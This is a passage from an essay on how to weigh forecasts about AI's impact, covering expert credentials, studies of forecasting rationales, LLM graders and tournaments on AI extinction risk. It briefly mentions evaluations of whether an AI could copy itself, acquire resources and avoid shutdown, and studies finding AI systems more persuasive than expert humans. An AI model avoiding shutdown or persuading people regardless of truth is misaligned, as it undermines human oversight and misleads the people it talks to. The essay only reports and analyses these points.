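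Trespassing is common because many questions belong to more than one field. To find out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers need paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Predicting the impact of AI requires at least as many fields, so almost everyone who does it confidently is trespassing in at least one of them.

Trespassers can defend themselves by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defenses rarely work. If someone's evidence settled the question, it would be hard to explain why the debate goes on. Skills do carry over between similar tasks. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. In another, historians trained in another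 country's history interpreted documents about a battle of the American Revolution better than high-school students did, but not as well as specialists in American history. Skills seem to help less when the tasks have less in common. A machine-learning researcher's skills should therefore carry over fairly well to a new kind of model and poorly to the labor market.

Ballantyne advises trespassers to learn the other field, keep to narrower questions, or work with someone who can test their answers. They can also make their claims conditional. A computer scientist who says "if employers adopt these systems as fast as they adopted email, most office work will change by 2035" leaves the question of how fast employers will adopt them to others. Readers can likewise check the speaker's credentials separately for each premise. Hinton's prizes, for example, support his forecast about neural networks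 but not his advice about radiologists.

Someone still has to decide where each field ends, and *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* challenges Ballantyne on who gets to decide. This is difficult with AI because machine-learning researchers could dismiss economists as outsiders who don't understand the technology, and economists could dismiss machine-learning researchers as outsiders who don't understand the economy.

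Pauling's case also supports Yudkowsky's principle. Once researchers had tested vitamin C, neither his Nobel Prizes nor his critics' medical degrees mattered much. Forecasters rarely have evidence this direct until the forecast date arrives.

### Arguments and names in the AI debate

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to use a survey to answer Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* that AI much smarter than people could be catastrophic. Etzioni asked AI researchers when such AI would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". He described this as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

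Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years." The danger they describe is that deploying a system more intelligent than the people who set its objectives may have unpredictable and irreversible effects.

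They were right that the survey didn't address this argument. It was about when superhuman AI would arrive, and even perfectly accurate answers wouldn't show whether that AI would be safe. Etzioni reasonably responded that scientists should use data to assess claims about risk, but his data were only about timing.

Dafoe and Russell also supported their argument with expert opinion. They cited Bostrom's own survey, in which more than half of the most-cited AI researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of those 100 researchers replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people. Dafoe and Russell also listed famous scientists who had pointed to the risks, including Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky. This was a fair answer to a claim about what experts think, but it does little to show that the experts are right. Even eminent experts can be wrong,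 as their own example of Ernest Rutherford shows. He was perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist when he dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky has since applied his principle to the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. On a page of the book's website titled "But experts don't all agree about the risks!", they advise readers to compare the arguments on both sides and judge for themselves. They also take the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature. By contrast, they say, practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be catastrophic. This seems right, but arguments are also harder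 to rely on in an immature field, because fewer of their premises have been tested.

Philosophers disagree about whether examining the arguments can settle a dispute between equals. Adam Elga thinks that if an equally qualified person disagrees with you, you should be only as confident that you are right as you would have been before you thought about the question. Weatherson argues that this makes sense only if the evidence behind your judgment adds nothing once the judgment itself is taken into account, which he denies. If Weatherson is right, someone who can see that one side has misread the evidence may count the mistake against that side.

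This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's advice for readers who can tell when someone has misread the evidence. Other readers should be more careful, because Alexander's experience with Velikovsky is a reason to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the quality of the arguments "mostly speaks for itself". They also say that scientists who dismiss the danger offer little counterargument. If true, that would be useful indirect evidence of the kind Goldman describes, but Yudkowsky and Soares are a party to the dispute, so a reader should check this claim by reading LeCun.

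Hinton doesn't seem to rely on the arguments alone either. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that his "independent personal assessment" of the chance that AI will kill everyone is over 50%, but he usually says 10% to 20% in public. He probably lowers his estimate because other experts are less worried. If so, he lets their opinions cut it by more than half, even though he can assess the technical arguments as well as anyone.

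## Whether better explanations go with more accurate forecasts

Anyone who judges forecasts by their explanations assumes that people who explain themselves well also tend to be right. Researchers can check this in forecasting tournaments, where many participants write a few sentences of reasons, called a rationale, next to each probability, by comparing the rationales with what happened. Most of the evidence comes from political and economic questions that took weeks or months to resolve, so it is a better guide to forecasts about next year than to forecasts about 2100.

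### What accurate forecasters write

A user of the forecasting website Good Judgment Open gave a 5% chance that Kim Jong Un would visit Seoul before October 2019, explaining that no North Korean leader had been there since the Korean War. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied 55,099 forecasts with written explanations by 2,284 users of the site, and compared the 500 most accurate users with the 500 least accurate.

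The accurate users wrote longer rationales, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks compared with 47 for the others. They used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often, and expressed less emotion and more uncertainty. They also wrote more about the past and less about the present and future. Their prose was harder to read, which counts against taking clear writing as a sign of clear thinking.

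A language model trained on these texts could tell the top 500 from the bottom 500 about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A similar model used only the first rationale each person had written, and 67 of the 100 people it ranked highest were in the more accurate half. Ranking people by the score of their first forecast did about as well, finding 62, but that score is available only after the event, while the rationale is available immediately.

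In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) looked for two habits of thought. One was the use of comparison classes, their name for reference classes. When a tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about how Kim behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of such a missile was in 2017, which is a start toward estimating how often these launches happen. The other habit was weighing both sides, marked by frequent use of "however", rather than listing reasons for one side, marked by frequent use of "moreover".

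Software scored the rationales for habits such as using comparison classes and weighing both sides. In a 2019 tournament with 485 paid online workers, accuracy correlated at 0.18 with using comparison classes and 0.20 with weighing both sides, but only 0.11 with listing many reasons. In the earlier IARPA tournament that produced the first superforecasters, the first two correlations were 0.32 and 0.28.

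A rough rule shows what such numbers mean. If two measures follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, a person in the top half on one of them is in the top half on the other with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If the correlation is r = 0.32, someone who uses comparison classes more than most has a 60% chance of being more accurate than most, compared with 50% for someone picked at random.

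Tone is a less reliable sign of accuracy. Tentative wording went with accuracy among the online workers (0.17) but hardly at all in the earlier tournament (0.03). Zong and colleagues also studied earnings forecasts by 19 financial analysts and found that an analyst's more accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements than their less accurate ones. They suggest that good forecasters generally hedge more than bad ones, but hedge less when they have good reason to be sure. A reader can't tell from a single confident forecast whether the forecaster is overconfident or has good reason to be sure.

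Forecasters' descriptions of their own reasoning were not very reliable either. In the last year of the earlier tournament, they could tick a box to say they had considered a comparison class. Ticking the box had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's reading of what they had written. Readers should therefore look for the comparison itself and give little credit for a claim to have made one.

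The organizers also tried rewarding good explanations by judging some participants on how well their rationales followed a training checklist, which begins with comparison classes. According to Karvetski and colleagues, this added about 21 words to the average rationale but improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for working in a team. Good rationales seem to be more a sign of a good forecaster than a way to become one. People who know that readers will grade their explanations can also learn to write what the graders want.

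### Language models as graders

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score 55,463 rationales from the earlier tournament, because word-counting software can't tell whether an argument makes sense. They described 60 patterns of reasoning in plain English, such as oversimplifying a complex situation, and GPT-4o scored each rationale on every pattern. A statistical model then combined each rationale's 60 scores into one. The researchers did the same with a newer set of rationales, and compared the AI's grades with other forecasters' ratings on both sets.

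| Rationales | Grader | Correlation with the accuracy of one forecast | Correlation with a forecaster's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55,463 from 2011–2015 | GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| The same | Older text-analysis software | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 5,190 from the final season | GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| The same | Other forecasters | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 42,809 on questions resolved in 2025 | GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.46 |
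| The same | Other forecasters | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The correlations are much higher in the last column because luck averages out over many forecasts. Even a well-reasoned forecast can score badly, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. By the rule above, a correlation of 0.19 raises the chance of being in the better half from 50% to 56%, and one of 0.51 raises it to 67%. The third column applies to someone who reads one essay about when AI will automate research, while the last column is closer for someone who has read ten or more explained forecasts by the same person.

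Forecasts tended to be more accurate when their rationales stated facts, were concrete, took account of how much time was left, and fit the probability given. They tended to be less accurate when forecasters relied on gut feeling, looked only for evidence on one side, oversimplified, or expressed extreme confidence. Causal stories appeared in 77% of the rationales and statistical reasoning in only 19%.

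The grades were much more useful for identifying bad forecasts than for picking out the best. Forecasts with rationales in the bottom ninth had Brier scores 0.13 worse than the median of other recent forecasts on the same question. In the third ninth from the bottom, the gap was only 0.04, and above that, accuracy improved very little as rationales got better. A poor explanation is therefore a good reason to discount a forecast, but an excellent explanation is hardly better evidence of accuracy than a sound one.

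Where a track record exists, it is still a better guide to a forecaster's overall accuracy. Forecasters' accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the AI's grades. Both figures partly reflect diligence, because this measure of accuracy gave more weight to people who answered more questions. But for a single forecast, the grade of its rationale was slightly more informative than the forecaster's past accuracy (0.16 against 0.13), which is some reason to read the rationale even when the forecaster has a good record.

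GPT-4o may have given higher grades to reasoning that fit what had happened, because its training data probably covered the events of 2011 to 2015. The newer set avoids this problem because its questions resolved in the summer of 2025, long after the model's training data ended. The correlation for single forecasts was only slightly lower there, at 0.16 compared with 0.19 in the older set.

### What human readers reward

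In the final season of the earlier tournament, forecasters rated the usefulness of each other's rationales from 1 to 5. Longer rationales got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count), but length had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the forecast. Raters also barely penalized extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign of a bad forecast. The raters were experienced forecasters who had already answered the same questions, so newspaper readers are unlikely to do better.

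The comparison was a little unfair to the human raters because GPT-4o could see each forecaster's probability and check whether it fit the reasons, while they couldn't. In the newer study, people rated how much each rationale helped them revise their own forecasts, and their ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the AI's did. But length was again the strongest influence on their ratings. People can recognize a good explanation to some extent, and they would probably do it better if they ignored its length.

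Researchers also use language models to grade the reasoning of AI forecasters, but it is hard to know how much to trust those grades. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), an AI grader's scores differed from people's by an average of 0.42 on a five-point scale. If nearly every rationale deserves a 3 or a 4, two graders can be that close without agreeing on which rationales are better. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), the AI's scores for 60 answers differed from people's by an average of only 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 10, yet the correlation between them was 0.34.

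### The reasons behind forecasts for 2025

Researchers have mostly compared rationales with outcomes for forecasts about politics or economics. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 is one of the few chances to do this for AI. It covers a survey of 421 people, most of whom had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Only a few dozen explained their answers, so the review can identify likely causes of the errors but can't offer correlations between reasons and accuracy.

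| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

Epoch AI describes the forecasts as good except for the one on Cybench, but it later raised the OSWorld result from 66% to 73%, which made the OSWorld forecast 13 points too low as well.

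The rationales suggest two reasons for the 20-point miss on Cybench. Many forecasters wrote that the benchmark would be hard but didn't extend the trend in its scores. Difficulty alone doesn't imply a particular score, so it is a weak reason for choosing 62% over 82%. Others argued that AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores because skill at hacking would bring unwelcome scrutiny. This point about incentives is sensible and would probably impress most readers, but those forecasters overestimated its effect.

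Forecasters gave good reasons for their predictions about SWE-bench Verified but still got the score wrong. They argued that the tasks suited the new reasoning models, that companies were working hard to improve their scores on this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that scores stopped near 80%.

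A forecaster's argument can be correct but address only part of the question. For example, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers from medium to high, which it did. Many had argued that AI wouldn't help experts invent truly new threats, and they seem to have been right. But under OpenAI's definition, the rating would also be high if AI gave meaningful help to people with only basic training.

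The survey's largest error was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Of the 33 people who gave reasons, 22 gave vague ones, such as that they had extended previous trends, without saying which. The survey had also given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 16/4.7 = 3.4 times its starting level. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the error and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest.

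In early 2025, before the results came in, a careful reader could have noticed the missing trend on Cybench, the overlooked condition in OpenAI's definition, and some RE-Bench forecasts above 1.82, which was about the highest score the test allowed. Forecasts below 0.9 on RE-Bench were too low, and the people who made them gave thin reasons, such as that they were guessing. But no one could have learned from the rationales that revenue would grow nearly fivefold or that SWE-bench scores would stall.

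### Prizes for persuasion

If good reasons lead to the truth, people who exchange them should move closer together. The organizers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament paid participants for rationales that persuaded others, yet few minds changed, even among the most active participants. These were the median forecasts on AI, as Hadshar reports them:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
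|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. In relative terms, the two groups disagreed most about the near future.

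Different expectations about when human-level AI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered and from 2% to 6% among the experts. Convincing everyone that it would arrive by then would therefore still have left the experts' estimate six times as high as the superforecasters'.

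The tournament wasn't a very good test of how much argument can change people's minds. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He complained that the organizers had spread the debate over 59 questions and assigned him at least 15, when he wanted to concentrate on the few that mattered most. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with a person who didn't see how an AI could understand causes and effects. After McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's work on the subject, he began to think the problem might be solvable.

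In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, other participants described practical problems. One usually waited more than a week for replies and by then had forgotten the details of his own reasoning. He also found most people's notes hasty and tiring to read. Another thought comment threads were a poor way to discuss anything so complicated and wished there had been calls.

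Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% and wondered whether the results should change his mind. He was tempted to defer to the forecasters when he thought of them as anonymous experts, but much less so after reading McCluskey's account of what some of them had argued. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. The studies of rationales support discounting forecasts that have poor reasons. But Alexander relied on a few arguments remembered by one of their opponents, and these may not have been the best ones.

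### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a narrower subject. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical. The worried participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

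The worried group and the skeptics forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and 167 times at the end. Argument didn't cause all of this small movement. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

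Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Stubbornness might explain some of it, since the researchers chose people who strongly disagreed, and such people may be harder to persuade than most.

The researchers also asked both groups to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds and would preferably be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics would worry more if it did, and the worried group would worry less if it didn't. Yet the researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

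An example from the study shows how even a good crux can leave people close to where they started. Suppose a worried participant starts at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of a reassuring result that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, while the opposite result would raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

It has to equal her starting estimate, because if she already expected the answer to lower it, she should lower it now. So the result she considers more likely has to move her estimate less than the other would. Here her estimate has an 80% chance of moving by less than five percentage points.

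The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' strongest cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could learn to make AI systems do what people want, while the skeptics' strongest cruxes were about deadly technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects, though often debated, weren't strong cruxes for either group. Both groups said that learning whether their own peers had changed their minds would be highly informative, so even after weeks on the arguments, participants were still relying partly on people they trusted.

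Much of the disagreement came from starting assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that long theoretical arguments were much use for forecasting. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. These starting points are difficult to grade as explanations. Both groups reasoned from a reference class, as accurate forecasters do, but they chose different ones.

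The skeptics and the worried group agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave a 40% chance. But the worried group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. They disagreed largely about speed, which also fits the tournament's figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

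### When persuasion works

An explanation may change people's minds for reasons that have little to do with its truth. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total, that compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and professional canvassers. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their subjects, did research beforehand, practiced for hours and could win £1,000.

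The AI system's advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match it when it had to write at human speed and keep its messages to human length. An earlier study, which tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 people, suggests the same, according to *How do AI models persuade?* by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that a model's persuasiveness in that study depended mainly on how many facts it used, rather than on its size or how well it tailored its messages to the listener.

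These experiments measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether they moved toward the truth. But the result fits well with the studies of rationales, in which readers preferred long explanations full of facts, even though facts are a weak sign of an accurate forecast and length is hardly a sign at all. Until recently, a long, well-sourced explanation at least showed that someone had put effort into it. Now an AI system can write one in minutes for any conclusion, and the system doesn't have to be expensive. Kobi Hackenburg, who led both studies, says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that developers can train very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as huge ones.

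Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the reasoning of three AI forecasting systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, alongside probabilities from experts and from Metaculus. Mantic made its forecasts on June 16, while the experts could answer until July 27, so a rationale may look better informed just because its author had up to six more weeks of news. An AI system's stated reasons, like a person's, may also not be the ones that produced its forecast. Bright Line Watch leaves questions on the page after they resolve, so readers can check whether the explanations they found most convincing came with the most accurate forecasts.

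## Whether anyone may speculate if no one is an expert

Credentials, track records and explanations all say less about 2050 than about next year. Some people conclude that nobody's long-run predictions about AI are worth hearing. Their argument has three steps:

1. Only experts' forecasts deserve any weight.
2. No one is an expert on AI's future.
3. So no forecast of AI's future deserves any weight.

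People often claim that no one is an expert on AI's future. Tyler Cowen, quoted in Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), points out that nobody alive when the printing press was new had any real idea of the changes it would bring. He thinks nobody, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and "your next door neighbor", can foresee AI's longer-term effects either. A reader of Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) went further and argued that there can't be AI experts at all, because nobody has properly defined intelligence.

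The conclusion follows from the premises, but "weight" can mean two things. Readers can defer to a forecast, adopting it because of who made it, or they can let the forecaster's reasons change their minds. It is plausible that only experts deserve deference. But if that is all the premise means, the argument shows only that we shouldn't defer to anyone about AI's future, and we could still learn from people's reasons.

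A forecast can be informative even if it doesn't come from an expert, so a lack of experts doesn't make every forecast worthless. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that extended the current trend beat most of the people. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, cite a review of 136 studies that compared professionals' judgments with mechanical formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the professionals in eight, with no difference in the other 65.

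### Where skill can develop

Whether anyone is an expert on AI's future depends on what people can learn to predict. Daniel Kahneman was known for studying how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and nurses whose intuitions are often right. They spent several years working out when to trust a professional's intuition, and to their surprise they mostly agreed. They concluded that the professional needs an environment regular enough for some signs to reliably predict what happens next, and long practice with quick and clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise say that experience must provide immediate and accurate feedback.

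An experienced fire commander can often sense that a building is about to collapse, because there are early signs and he has seen many fires. A stock trader can't learn to predict share prices this way, because if public information reliably predicted a price, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. One early-20th-century physician often suspected that patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true.

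People can become skilled at predicting an uncertain environment. Good poker players lose many hands, but they learn which bets pay off on average. This matters for AI because critics sometimes treat any failed prediction as proof that nobody can predict anything.

Before Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about how good experts are because they had studied different kinds of task. Researchers who thought experts were poor had mostly studied people who predict behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while those who thought experts were good had studied people who work on things that stay the same, such as physicists. Shanteau listed astronomers, chess masters, livestock judges and insurance analysts as skilled, and stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts as poor performers. Nurses, physicians and auditors were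 on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be very good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at spotting fraud.

So whether someone is an expert on AI's future depends on which part of it you mean. The comparison below applies the conditions above to four questions and adds another condition that Armstrong and Sotala take from this research, whether the problem can be broken into smaller ones.

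| Question | Stable patterns | Repetition | Prompt feedback | Can be broken down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's benchmark scores | Fairly regular trends, though the pace can change | Many models and tests every year | Within months | Yes, into computing power, training methods and so on |
| An AI company's revenue next year | Fast but uneven growth | A few companies, every year | Within a year | Yes, into number of customers and what they pay |
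| Employment in ten years | Effects of past technologies, if AI is like them | Few similar cases | After ten years | Partly, into what AI can do, who adopts it and how much work people want done |
| Human extinction from AI | None known | None | None that anyone could learn from | On paper, but nobody can check most of the parts |

Over a 30-year career, a person could make 30 one-year forecasts of a company's revenue and learn from each result. She could make only three consecutive ten-year forecasts of employment, and would learn the last result as she retired. She could never learn from a forecast of extinction. The claim that no one is an expert is therefore probably true of extinction but false of next year's benchmark scores. Revenue and employment fall somewhere in between.

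The questions people can learn to answer often differ from the ones they most want answered. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a Metaculus question about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters had together put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined human intelligence as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. That definition made the question precise enough to score but removed most of what made it interesting.

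Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply only to intuition. A forecaster who has had no chance to develop a reliable intuition might still be able to work out the answer, as astronomers do with catastrophic asteroid impacts. Armstrong and Sotala think forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have almost none of the features that favor experts. They add that an expert can improve her chances of being right by splitting the problem into parts and practicing on related questions that do give feedback. The conditions are a reason to distrust an expert's hunch about 2100, however confident she is, because people can't reliably tell their skilled intuitions from their unskilled ones.

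### What disagreement shows

Armstrong and Sotala also think that disagreement "strikes at the very heart" of expertise. We listen to experts because their skills and experience should lead them to the right answer. If many people with the same skills and experience reach opposite answers, something else must be producing those answers, so we should discount the answers.

If half of the experts expect human-level AI in 2040 and the other half expect it in 2090, the two errors will add up to at least 50 years whenever it arrives, so the average expert will be wrong by at least 25 years. Gaps of this size were common in Armstrong and Sotala's data, which is good evidence that those experts, as a group, couldn't predict when human-level AI would arrive. But it doesn't show that all of them were bad at it, since in the example one half could be exactly right, though we wouldn't know which.

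The argument also depends on the experts having gone through the same process, and in AI they often haven't. A machine-learning researcher and an economist may disagree because each knows something the other doesn't. In that case, their disagreement is a reason to combine what they know rather than throw out both forecasts.

*Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) asked Americans why experts disagree about 56 forecasts on various subjects. People with little education, or who said they knew little about the topic, were the most likely to think the experts were incompetent. Those who said they knew more tended to suspect bias. The most educated, and those who did best on tests of thinking, were the most likely to blame the complexity and randomness of the world. Each explanation calls for a different response. We should ignore incompetent experts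 and correct for biased ones, but if the world is hard to predict, we should keep listening to the experts and expect larger errors.

Inconsistency seems a better reason than disagreement to doubt someone's expertise. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested a measure of skill that doesn't require knowing the right answers:

skill index = discrimination / inconsistency.

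A person scores well by responding differently to different cases and similarly when a case is repeated. Among 20 students doing mental arithmetic, rankings by this index had a correlation of 0.46 with rankings by accuracy. Among 12 golfers, the correlation was 0.68. Someone can score high and still be inaccurate, because they can be consistently wrong, but a skilled person shouldn't score low. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 did poorly by this standard, since changing the form of the question doubled their estimate of how long machines would take to outperform people. Different people answered the two versions, so this shows inconsistency in the group and not in any one researcher.

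Weiss and colleagues also note that people can agree on poor answers. If everyone in a field agreed about 2050, they wouldn't necessarily know more about it than people who disagreed with one another.

Disagreement can even be a reason to trust experts on the points where they agree. Dellsén, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, argues that a group that accepts an unjustified theory probably reaches consensus too easily, and so would probably agree on other things too. A group's agreement on one question is therefore stronger evidence that its consensus is justified if the group disagrees about many related questions. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a field's consensus is justified, and that fields with a justified consensus have open disputes on related questions 80% of the time, while fields with an unjustified one have them only 40% of the time. Learning about such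 disputes doubles the odds that the consensus is justified from 7:3 to 14:3, which raises the probability to 82%.

In 1956 a panel of geneticists reported to the American public on the dangers of atomic radiation. They presented a common position and left out how much they disagreed about the uncertainties and the method of calculation, apparently because they feared losing their authority. If Dellsén is right, reasonable readers might have trusted them more had they been open about their disagreement.

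AI offers something close to such a case. The worried experts and the skeptics who argued for eight weeks in 2023 remained far apart on existential catastrophe, but both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They were only 22 people, and Dellsén's argument is about whether the experts' evidence justifies a belief, which doesn't guarantee that the belief is true. Still, their disagreement about catastrophe is a poor reason to expect little change, because both groups thought large change was very likely.

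### "Nothing much will change" as a forecast

People who dismiss all forecasts of AI's impact usually live as if the world will stay much as it is, which is itself a strong forecast. Someone who expects American unemployment to stay below 10% until 2050, for example, must believe that AI will stop improving, that employers will be slow to use it, or that people will find other work. If nobody is an expert on AI's future, nobody is an expert on any of these questions. The argument that no forecast deserves weight therefore applies to a forecast of little change as much as to a forecast of catastrophe.

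Alexander calls the mistake of reasoning that we have no idea what will happen, so it will be fine, the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". He accuses Cowen of it, a little unfairly, since Cowen wrote that AI is very likely to "overturn most of our apple carts". Cowen thinks that extinction is one of many distant possibilities and that society should go ahead with AI anyway, as it did with fire and the printing press. But if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, it is hard to see how Cowen knows that extinction is a distant possibility.

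Alexander looks for an argument that would fill this gap. One candidate is that none of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture began has killed everyone. He replies that a more intelligent species has descended from a less intelligent one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*, and that the newer species wiped out the older one each time. Neither comparison is obviously the right one. Another candidate is that so many things could happen that each must be unlikely. Alexander responds by imagining a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists or missionaries, or they might want to buy uranium. We could easily think of a hundred such stories, but this wouldn't reduce the chance that the aliens kill us to 1%.

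The last candidate is to assume something won't happen until there is evidence that it will. Alexander says doctors reasoned this way early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people, although nobody had yet studied whether it could.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance isn't much better, because the probability depends on which alternatives we list, not on ignorance alone. He says that if you know nothing about a statement, you should give it a 50% chance. Extinction then gets 50% if the alternative is survival, but 33% if the alternatives are survival and the collapse of civilization.

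The computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used to say that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years. Someone who really doesn't know would give a range about that wide. If we spread the probability evenly over those years, the chance that it arrives within 20 years is (20 − 5)/(500 − 5), or 3%. If we spread it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the years from 5 to 50 get as much probability as the years from 50 to 500, the chance is ln(20/5)/ln(500/5), or 30%. Both are reasonable ways to express McCarthy's answer, and neither puts the chance close to zero.

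A person who expects little change may have good evidence. Predicting no change worked well on many questions in the 2022 tournament and has worked so far for employment, though it has failed badly on AI benchmarks. But if she cites this record, she is forecasting from evidence like any other forecaster, so she can no longer say that all forecasts of AI are worthless.

### Changing demands for experts

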